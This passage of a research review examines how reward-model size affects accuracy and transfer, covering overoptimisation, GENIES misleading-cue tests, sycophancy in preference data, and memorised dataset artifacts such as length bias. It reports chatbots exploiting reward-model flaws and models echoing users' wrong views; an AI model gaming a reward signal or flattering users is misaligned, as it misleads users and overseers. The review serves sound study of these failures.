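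Other RMGAP results roughly indicate how much data and base model contribute at a fixed size. The first Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7%. Its successor, built on a Llama model of the same size with newly curated data, scored 68.0%. A version of the successor built on Qwen3 8B scored 70.0%. The new training recipe added about 3 points and the change of base model added 2. Each gain was about as big as the gain from a large increase in size in the controlled comparisons.

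To show inverse scaling, a study would need to train several sizes of model from one family, repeat each run, use the same labels throughout and tune the settings for each size. None of these leaderboard comparisons meets that standard.

### Does size help more when the model writes out its judgement?

Greater size could plausibly help a generative model, because it can work through a maths problem before judging the answers, and a larger model will solve more of the problems. A scalar model has to score both answers in a single step. Chen and colleagues' largest models did especially well on maths and coding. On RM-Bench, their best 32B model judged 91.8% of maths pairs and 74.1% of coding pairs correctly, while the best earlier models scored 73% and 63%.

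Both studies that started from Qwen2.5 reported results on RewardBench, so they can be roughly compared. The generative model gained 6.2 points between 7B and 32B (from 85.2% to 91.4%). Wang, Lin and colleagues' scalar models gained only 1.5 to 3.6 points from 7B to 72B, depending on the training set, despite a size increase more than twice as large. But the scalar models started higher, at 89% to 92%, and had less room to improve. On this benchmark, size mainly helped the generative models catch up with the scalar ones. The two studies also used different training data, and only one corrected for style.

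Chen and colleagues also compared each generative model with the chat model it started from, and found that the relative improvement from training grew roughly in line with size. So the larger models' advantage did not come only from a better starting point, a possibility that Le and colleagues' results leave open. The trend is based on only three model sizes.

They also tested whether written reasoning was responsible for the accuracy, but only at 32 billion parameters. A model trained on the same data to give just the verdict averaged 77.4% on the three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for the one that reasoned first. Almost all of the difference came from RM-Bench and RMB. Without the same comparison at 7 billion, we can't tell whether reasoning improves accuracy more in a large model than in a small one.

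Zhou and Li's results for Qwen3 models show large gains from size when the models are given only a prompt. When asked to rank the four responses, the 8B model had an accuracy of 57.8% and the 235B model 69.8%. When asked to give each response a separate mark out of ten, they had accuracies of 45.0% and 58.1%. Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as mistakes, and marks out of ten often tie. These gains of 12 and 13 points are much larger than any average gain in the scalar studies, but the 235B model also differs from the 8B model in being a later release and in using only 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

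The way the researchers extract a judgement matters even more. They also asked Qwen3 8B whether each response was good and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. This took the 8B model from 45.0% with marks out of ten to 67.1%, not far behind the 235B model's best result. Part of the apparent benefit of size may therefore be that large models handle an awkward question format better.

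Size also did little to make rankings stable. Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed the same. The 235B model kept the same ranking in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the 8B scalar model. A judge whose rankings change when a user rephrases a request would be a poor guide for training a chatbot, even if it is right fairly often.

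### Does size still help when a chatbot trains against the reward model?

The tests so far use a fixed set of responses. During reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on and towards answers it overrates. If the drift goes too far, the chatbot's score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls, which is called overoptimisation.

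Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people rate every version of a chatbot would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the true scores and used its labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the true score.

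They used two methods. In best-of-*n*, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In the other method, reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. To compare them, the researchers measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original chatbot's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For best-of-*n* it is about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 4.5 when *n* is 256. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas described the gain in true score well:

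$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first term, *αd*, is the benefit of moving towards answers that the proxy scores highly. The second is the harm from the proxy's mistakes, which grows faster than the benefit. The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods. In the best-of-*n* formula, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where the gain is *α*²/4*β*. Halving *β* therefore doubles both the distance a chatbot can move before its true score starts to fall and its maximum gain. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the peak is at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1).

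Larger proxies did better. As the proxy grew, *β* fell smoothly, so the true score peaked later and higher. For best-of-*n*, *α* also rose, while for reinforcement learning a single value of *α* fitted all sizes. One weakness in this evidence about size is that the true score came from an even larger reward model of the same general kind, so a large proxy may have agreed with it partly because the two had similar quirks.

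Wang, Lin and colleagues ran a best-of-*n* test at larger sizes. A 7B chatbot wrote 256 answers to each prompt, and their 7B and 72B reward models, trained on the Stack Exchange votes, each chose the best one. Both models chose from the same answers, so any difference in quality comes from the reward model. An AI judge then scored the choices on two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, which instructs its judge to value helpful, relevant and concise answers, the 72B model's choices were clearly better. On AlpacaEval, whose judge tends to favour long answers, the difference appeared only after a correction for length.

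Two studies from autumn 2026 extend this work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data limits the gain, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, *p* is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt, and *σ* is the spread of true rewards.

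The data limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the true reward of each of those could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies at most about *σ*√(2 ln *N*) above the average. The possible gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the logarithm and raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

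This limit holds for any method of learning from the comparisons, whatever the size of the reward model. But the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to responses they haven't seen. A larger model should do this better, so the limit doesn't rule out a benefit from size.

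Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula on real models, using a 70B reward model as the ground truth and training proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation at all three sizes, though its height may still depend on model size.

The most direct recent evidence on size comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained chatbots to write stories, with generative reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. At each step the chatbot wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked the better one, and the chatbot learned from the choice. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the judges' training data and later rated the chatbots. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a gap of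 100 points conventionally means the higher-rated side wins about 64% of the time.

Larger judges generally produced better chatbots, even when the judge was larger than the chatbot. With a 4B chatbot and judges that gave only a verdict, the peak rating was 1488 for a 4B judge, 1549 for an 8B judge and 1719 for a 14B judge, nearly matching the 1736 that an 8B chatbot reached with a 4B judge. Across all runs with verdict-only judges, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a rating about 136 points higher, a gap at which the higher-rated chatbot wins about 69% of the time. For judges that reasoned before answering, the increase was 116 points.

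In one exception, the 8B reasoning judge led to a slightly higher peak than the 14B reasoning judge (1507 against 1451). These are single runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

The same experiments show that a more accurate judge isn't always a better one to train against. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but the verdict-only judges led to higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Chatbots trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. In a separate test with a 4B reasoning judge, a version saved partway through the judge's training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better chatbot than a later version with 82.3%. So even where size raises a judge's preference accuracy on new data, the chatbot may not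 improve equally.

The ratings call for some caution because the 32B rater may share the judges' preferences, especially those of the verdict-only judges. It comes from the same Qwen3 family as the judges and gives only verdicts. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen model compare stories from the two kinds of chatbot, the chatbots trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even. Highly rated stories also weren't always varied. In the run with a 4B chatbot and a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

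## On which tests do larger preference models do worse?

Most of the test data so far came from datasets built to train or grade chatbots. In those datasets, the features that usually mark a good answer tend to remain reliable, so a model that has learned them well keeps doing well. Size helps much less when a test's designers have made a familiar feature misleading. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built a large set of such tests for reward models (also called preference models) and found that, on average, accuracy on the misleading tests did not rise with size. The evidence that larger models do worse is weaker, and most of it comes from language models that answer questions, not from reward models.

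### What GENIES tests

Clymer and colleagues assembled 69 pairs of source and target datasets. Many are "extreme" shifts, in which the target looks very different from the source but contains no trap. For example, a model might learn to judge Python programs and then be tested on questions about US history, or learn on easy puzzles and be tested on hard ones. The others are "probing" shifts, which the team designed to catch a specific error, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong or repeating a popular misconception.

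In most of the datasets, one response is clearly good and the other clearly bad. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with the labels 94% of the time, so noisy labels should matter less here than in everyday helpfulness data.

The team trained LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, a related project. They trained each model with LoRA for only 100 steps and kept the version with the lowest loss on evaluation data.

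The 30B model did well on many of the extreme shifts. After training only on Python tasks, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. However, the probing shifts tested whether the model had learned to recognise when a response follows its instructions, and the results mostly suggested that it had not.

### An offer of $100 to disobey

One simplified prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks. It forbids answering in capital letters but mentions that the responder would get $100 for doing so. A reward model that had learned to check instructions would score "dog" above "DOG".

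The source data for this test are ordinary instructions and exam questions. On these, the rules "choose the response that follows the instruction" and "choose the response a typical person online would write" nearly always pick the same response. Training can't distinguish between them because both give a low penalty. They pick different responses only when someone offers money for disobeying, in this case $100, because a typical person might well take it.

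The full test also offers other rewards, such as a free personal trainer. The 30B model chose the obedient response about 50% of the time, a figure calculated from the team's published scores. A version trained on maths questions chose it 45.6% of the time. These reward models did not consistently favour the bribe, but they did no better than chance on an easy question. A 30B model trained on similar examples reached 92%, so lack of ability wasn't the reason.

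To see what the reward models had learned instead, Clymer and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that needs no preference labels. It uses the original language model to measure how predictable each response is:

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r} \log P(t \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})$$

Here |*r*| is the number of tokens in the response. The rule picks the response with the higher average, which is the more predictable text (the one with lower perplexity). The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 30B model's probing tests.

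| Trained on | What the correct response does | Reward model | Predictability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Obeys despite a reward for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| US history | Is unhelpful, as the instruction asks | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Code | Is wrong, as the instruction asks | 42.4 | 18.4 |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoids a tempting error in a trick question | 13.2 | 36.8 |
| Code | Avoids a common misconception | 58.8 | 40.7 |
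| Pattern puzzles | Doesn't repeat the user's mistake | 94.4 | 51.6 |

Scores of 12% and 13% are much worse than guessing, so the reward model usually preferred the wrong answer on those tests. The last row shows that the source of the training data matters too. A model trained on pattern puzzles almost never favoured a response that repeated the user's mistake, while one trained on general instructions and exam questions was right only about 42% of the time.

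Across all 69 shifts, the 30B model preferred the more predictable response in 70% of pairs and the response labeled better in 66%.

However, the reward models probably weren't measuring predictability itself. If they had learned it as a cue in training, they should have relied on it more when it worked better on the source data, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). When the team trained on sources where the predictable response was usually the wrong one, the link with the rule disappeared but didn't reverse. Clymer and colleagues suggest, on evidence they call weak, that fine-tuning picks up features more easily when they are common in internet text, such as a helpful and agreeable voice, and that these features happen to occur with predictable wording.

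### What changed with size

On the extreme shifts, accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster than the accuracy of the predictability rule. On the probing shifts, it did not improve on average. Some individual shifts may well show inverse scaling, since gains on other shifts could offset those losses in the average. But the same shifts were mostly hard for models of every size. Across the 69 shifts, the correlation between each smaller model's accuracy and the 30B model's was 0.74 for the 3B model, 0.90 for the 7B and 0.95 for the 13B.

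More worryingly, larger reward models shared more of their mistakes with the predictability rule. Of the pairs that either the model or the rule got wrong, the share that both got wrong grew with model size. Better accuracy alone would reduce this overlap. If two judges make unrelated mistakes on 40% of pairs each, the overlap is 25%, and if they improve to 30% each, it falls to about 18%.

Faulty labels could explain part of the rise. When a pair is mislabelled, two judges that are both right will both be marked wrong, and such pairs make up a larger share of the remaining "mistakes" as the judges improve. About 6% of the checked labels were faulty, so this effect probably matters on the easier shifts. It does not explain the probing shifts well, because accuracy did not improve there.

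The four models also cover only a tenfold range of sizes, and the smallest comes from a different project with its own learning rate. GENIES is good evidence that a larger reward model can fail to benefit from its size, but it doesn't show that the larger model is usually worse on this kind of test.

### Inverse scaling in language models

Some of the probing tests come from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 Anthropic project led by Ethan Perez that used language models to write test questions. One group of questions measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. Perez and colleagues found that larger language models repeated the user's view more often.

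These questions mostly have no correct answer, so the trend counts as inverse scaling only if agreeing with the user counts as an error. The trend may also partly reflect ability, because a model has to infer a user's politics from a short biography before it can echo them. A small model that can't make this inference will seem less sycophantic than it would if it could.

That finding is about the answers language models give, not the scores reward models assign. But a reward model starts out as a language model, so if the larger language model has a stronger association between a user's opinions and the likely reply, the reward model trained from it starts with that association too.

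The Inverse Scaling contest also tested language models, and Clymer and colleagues borrowed some of its datasets for GENIES. The contest's "distractor" explanation, that models do an easier task instead of the real one, fits the GENIES results well if larger models do the easier task better. On some of the contest's tasks, though, accuracy recovered in a much larger model. This could happen if medium-sized models can do only the distractor task and very large ones can also do the real one.

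Reward models might recover in the same way, and GENIES doesn't rule this out because it stops at 30 billion parameters. But there is reason to expect a smaller recovery. The contest's prompts state the real task, and a sufficiently capable model can follow it, whereas a reward model has to infer its task from labelled pairs. If two rules fit those pairs equally well, even a perfect model can't tell from the labels which one the developers meant.

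### Do preference labels reward flattery?

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of this ambiguity. Users are often right, and then the better answer agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in Anthropic Helpful, one of the datasets in Le and colleagues' comparison. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a regression that predicted the human choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

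The regression matched the human choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data had reached about 72%, and Le and colleagues' 8B models did about as well. This isn't a fair comparison of a small model with much larger ones, because the test pairs weren't identical and GPT-4 read the text for the regression. Still, the results suggest that a few describable features, including agreement with the user, account for most of what anyone can predict in these labels.

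Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It usually scored truthful responses higher, but sometimes it favoured a well-written response that confirmed a user's mistake. When they used it to pick the best of several answers, it chose less truthful ones than the same model did with an added prompt in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. As with the $100 offer, the model could distinguish the responses but didn't do so by default. They did not compare reward models of different sizes.

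Two studies from 2026 suggest a smaller role for preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. The researchers, working at Meta, had an AI grader rate how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They covered three datasets: Anthropic's human comparisons, user votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

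| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreement is a weak cue overall. A judge that always picked the more agreeable response, and chose at random between ties, would be right about 55% of the time in Anthropic's data and about 51% of the time in Community Alignment.

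The last row matters more for transfer. Chatbot Arena voters often preferred the response that agreed with an invalid moral claim, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the one that didn't. A reward model that learned the Chatbot Arena pattern would lose accuracy on Community Alignment, and a larger model might learn the pattern more exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train reward models of different sizes on these data, so this is a prediction. They also warn that annotators could have good reasons to prefer agreement in a dataset full of valid claims, but a model trained on it could still learn that agreement itself is good.

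*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three open chatbots of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction training, in which the chatbots learned to follow instructions from example answers. On one of the tests, the questions from Perez and colleagues, models trained only on large amounts of text echoed the user 71% to 72% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% after instruction training.

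In the preference stage, these chatbots were trained directly on pairs, with no separate reward model, so the study can't show how reward models behave. But it does show where a reward model built on a chat model, as Le and colleagues' were, could get a preference for agreement even if its gold labels don't favor it.

### Judging research proposals

Newer and more capable models can also do badly at judging work that has no checkable answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, was better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only judgements researchers made with strong confidence, and only pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

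That left 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of them, while the team estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Almost every model the team tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. It would do at least as well as Fable 5, which got about 55 answers right, roughly one time in 26. If ten models guessed independently, the best of them would do that well about a third of the time.

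The models may have relied on a misleading cue. Each proposal answered a research question, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, and random guessing would do at least that badly less than 2% of the time. Answering the question is normally a strength, but the experts seem to have cared more about something else here, perhaps whether the research would work.

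The experts' labels were also hard to produce. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only an estimated 53% of the time. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The models in *TASTE* answered from a prompt, without training on the researchers' labels, and they differ in much more than size, so the paper doesn't test how gold-trained reward models scale. It is useful mainly as a warning that greater general ability may not bring better judgement on a new kind of comparison.

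### When learning a cue better lowers accuracy

In all the clearest failures, a cue that usually marks a good response points to the bad one: helpful wording when the user asked for unhelpful wording, or agreement when the user is wrong. Suppose the cue picks out the better response in a share *c* of target pairs, and a model goes along with the cue in a share *f* of pairs, whether or not the cue is right. The model's accuracy is then

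$$fc + (1-f)(1-c)$$

Suppose a larger model follows a cue 90% of the time and a smaller one 80%. On a dataset where the cue is right in 80% of pairs, the larger model scores 74% and the smaller one 68%. On a dataset where the cue is right in only 20%, the larger model scores 26% and the smaller one 32%. The larger model is better at spotting the cue, which puts it six points ahead on the first dataset and six behind on the second. On most existing preference datasets the common cues are probably right more often than not, which would help explain why the larger model won 22 of Le and colleagues' 24 transfers.

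The formula assumes that a model can't detect when the cue is wrong, but larger models sometimes can. For example, the larger model did better on Wang, Lin and colleagues' adversarial tests. A test with a misleading cue therefore doesn't always favour the smaller model. Size can help when a more capable model would detect the flaw and the training labels already penalise it.

The GENIES failures are different because the source data contained almost nothing to distinguish the cue from the intended rule. On some shifts, a handful of examples fixed this. When Clymer and colleagues replaced about six of the 650 training examples with examples from the target, accuracy on the test of repeating users' mistakes rose sharply. A preference for shorter responses was much harder to remove. The 30B model kept using length even when a tenth of its training examples contradicted that preference.

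## What accidental features of a dataset do reward models learn?

Researchers deliberately built most of the misleading cues described so far into their tests, but ordinary preference datasets also contain misleading cues by accident. If raters mostly preferred one chatbot's answers, a reward model can do well by recognising that chatbot's style. That style is a dataset artifact, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset because of how people built it, but may predict nothing elsewhere. Reward models learn several such artifacts, and the few studies that vary model size suggest that larger models rely less on some of them, but not all.

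### Measuring what a model memorises

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for preference pairs that a reward model gets right only if it has trained on them. Their measure is called counterfactual memorisation. For each pair, it is

$$CM = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the response the person preferred. A high value means that the model couldn't work out this preference from the rest of the data and had to memorise it.

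Suppose someone asks whether a tomato is a fruit and prefers the answer "Yes" to a long paragraph. Models trained on this pair give the short answer an average probability of 0.90. Models that weren't trained on it give 0.30, because people usually preferred the fuller answer in the other pairs. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.60. If the person had preferred the paragraph, the average probabilities for the paragraph might be 0.95 and 0.88, a difference of only 0.07. The difference alone can mislead, since averages of 0.20 and 0.13 would also give 0.07, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

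For each dataset, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. They held out all of a person's pairs together, so a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from their other choices.

One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,396 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 chatbots on a scale of 1 to 100. The other is the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs. Its raters picked the best of four answers, all written by the same Llama model.

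The team trained for three passes through the data to study memorisation, even though accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one. The extra passes lowered accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A reward model stopped at its highest held-out accuracy would probably memorise less, but Le and colleagues also trained their models for three passes.

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the team described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They added information about the raters and chatbots, then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's trained and held-out averages. On PRISM, the network explained 56% of the variation in the trained average and 52% in the held-out average. On Community Alignment, the figures were 63% and 38%. The team then estimated how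 much each feature contributed to the predictions. These estimates are associations, so they can't prove that the reward models used a particular feature.

### Easy pairs, familiar chatbots and long answers

The models most strongly memorised pairs with a clear winner. In PRISM, the probability after training on a pair rose with the gap between the person's two ratings, but the held-out probability hardly changed. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of memory, arguing that an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the close calls. But the training penalty keeps falling as the model widens the score gap on a pair it already gets right, so the model can easily reduce the penalty on easy pairs.

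There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, the training objective for PRISM included an extra term based on the rating gap, which may have caused part of the effect. Community Alignment showed the same pattern without such a term, but the gap there was an estimate based on prompts that several people had answered. Second, a large gap in one person's ratings shows that this person felt strongly, but other people might not find the choice obvious.

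In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written each response. The reward models favoured certain chatbots, largely the ones that people favoured. When a person preferred the answer from a less popular chatbot, the models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. This cue is only partly accidental, because popular chatbots probably write better answers on average. But it is useless on a target dataset where both responses come from the same chatbot, as in Community Alignment.

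The builders of Community Alignment recruited a second wave of raters to include more people without higher education. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in that wave. The models never received anyone's education level. The team found no difference in these raters' English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the models had memorised the group's traits through its prompts and preferences.

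I'd be less sure of that conclusion if the group's choices were simply harder to predict.

A model would then get the group's pairs wrong when it hadn't seen them but could still memorise them in training, so the scores would look the same even if it couldn't recognise the group.

Length and compliance, by contrast, mattered more for pairs the models had not seen than for pairs they had. On unseen pairs, the models tended to favour longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked. They had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the preferred response in the most memorised pairs was often very brief, sometimes a single word.

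Memorised exceptions don't help on a new dataset, so the reward model relies on its general preference for long, compliant answers. This could hurt transfer a lot, most of all on harmlessness data, where the better response is often a refusal.

Agreement with the user had little effect overall. The models did worse on unseen pairs when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question, so they don't seem to have favoured this kind of flattery by default.

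### What changed in a model three times the size

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. To save computing time, they used eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair, keeping 80% of the data in each training set. The larger model gave slightly higher probabilities to the preferred responses in pairs it had trained on but barely improved on unseen pairs, so memorisation rose slightly. The same features predicted memorisation, most strongly the chatbot's identity, the rating gap and the complexity of the response.

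So tripling the size did not make the model less dependent on these artifacts. The result is weak evidence about transfer, though, because the unseen pairs came from the same dataset. The estimates are also noisy because there were only two held-out runs per pair. The team treats the experiment as a check on the 1B findings and draws no conclusions about models above 10B parameters.

### How far does "choose the longer answer" get?

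Length is the easiest artifact to check because it only requires counting words. Le and colleagues report how often the preferred response was longer in each of their six datasets.

| Dataset | Category | Preferred response is longer | Average length of preferred response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpful | 59% | 56 |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpful | 56% | 389 |
| UltraFeedback | Helpful | 56% | 275 |
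| Anthropic Harmless | Harmless | 43% | 38 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | 38% | 82 |
| RAIL | Harmless | 34% | 47 |

A rule that always chooses the longer response would score about 59% on Anthropic Helpful and 34% on RAIL. Always choosing the shorter response would score about 66% on RAIL, ignoring ties.

The Qwen 8B model trained on HelpSteer3 gold labels scored 58.40% on Anthropic Helpful, no better than the length rule. The Llama 8B model scored 60.98%, about two points better. The comparison is approximate because the length shares may come from a different split of the data than the 2,332 test pairs.

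The Qwen model had clearly learned much more than length, since it scored 79% on HelpSteer3 itself, where the length rule would score about 56%. But little of what it had learned seems to have helped on Anthropic Helpful. Splitting the target pairs by whether the longer response was preferred would test for a length rule directly. A model that used only length would get every pair right in one group and every pair wrong in the other. Le and colleagues don't report this split.

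The table also shows that none of the 24 transfers crossed between helpfulness and harmlessness, so length always predicted preference in the same direction in the source and the target. If a larger model followed the length rule on 90% of pairs and a smaller one on 80%, the larger would lead by 1.8 points on Anthropic Helpful but trail by 3.2 on RAIL. A transfer between the two categories would be a harder test of whether size helps.

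### Do larger reward models have less length bias?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wordier version of the same answer (about 480 words) and an incorrect answer of about 180 words. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

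An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, had the well-known bias towards length. It scored at chance when the correct answer was concise, but did well when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Two of these were Skywork models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, which share a training pipeline and are both from the Qwen3 family. The smaller one was right 79.3% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 67.5% when it was wordy. The larger one scored 84.9% and 71.0%. The larger model was more accurate in both cases, but the gap between concise and wordy answers grew from 11.8 points to 13.9.

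Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. The models then too often scored an incorrect short answer above a correct long one. There is no reason to expect a larger model trained on the same data to avoid this bias.

Other biases did shrink as models got larger. The team took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The 0.6B Skywork model agreed with the wrong suggestion 43% of the time and the 8B model 24%. When the suggestion was right, the 0.6B model agreed 84% of the time and the 8B model 96%. But an 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI agreed with wrong suggestions 58% of the time, so training seems to matter at least as much as size.

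The team also tried to remove each bias from the finished models. For length, they took the average internal state for wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction *p* that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from each internal state *h* before the model computed its score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The gap between concise and wordy answers narrowed, and average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method failed for agreement with the user because it reduced agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Length seems to be a fairly separate cue inside these models, while agreement is hard to separate from signs of a good answer.

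Evidence from larger models is mixed. Length influenced Wang, Lin and colleagues' 72B model less than their smaller ones, but it was hard to stop Clymer and colleagues' 30B model from relying on length. Training data may explain this difference better than model size does.

### Judging pictures without looking at them

Reward models that judge answers about images provide an especially clear example of a shortcut. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model separately on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on held-out data from the training dataset and 68.1% on the other two.

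The team then trained and tested the model on the text without the images. Accuracy on the source datasets fell by only 1.2 points on average, and on one of them, POVID, it was still 99.5%. Nobody can tell whether a description of a picture is right without seeing the picture, so the model must have been using the wording. POVID's rejected responses were made by inserting errors into correct answers, which often added irrelevant details, so a model could spot them by their extra description.

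Li and colleagues tested the POVID-trained model on RLHF-V, a dataset in which people had corrected a model's mistakes. Its accuracy was 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Length may be part of the reason, because the preferred response was longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. But when the team balanced the lengths in each source test set, the text-only models were nearly as accurate as before, so they had learned other cues too.

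More data of the same kind didn't help much. A model trained on 3,000 prompts from the third dataset, VLFeedback, averaged 78.8% on the other two, and one trained on 79,000 prompts averaged 79.3%.

Among models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones did better overall, but all three did badly on the hardest transfer, from POVID to RLHF-V. This would be expected if the models could learn to predict the POVID labels while making almost no use of the image.

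The team's remedy was to change which examples counted most. They trained a second copy of the model without images and gave each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{full}}}$$

where the two terms are the training penalties of the text-only copy and the full model. Pairs that the text-only copy found hard therefore counted for more. Average accuracy on new datasets rose by 6.4 points for the 2B model, 6.8 for the 4B model and 10.4 for the 8B model, while the 8B model lost 1.2 points on familiar data. The largest model gained the most, which suggests that it had abilities that ordinary training on these datasets had left unused.

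### When the raters wanted something else

Some of the accuracy that a reward model loses on a new dataset may be due to differences in raters' preferences rather than to artifacts. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the traits that raters favoured in PRISM, the MultiPref dataset and votes from a chatbot arena. Raters favoured politeness in PRISM (with a strength of 0.15) and MultiPref (0.14), but hardly at all in the arena data (0.01). The arena voters didn't favour less harmful responses either. A reward model that learned to reward politeness from PRISM would lose accuracy on the arena votes, even though it had learned the PRISM raters' preferences correctly.

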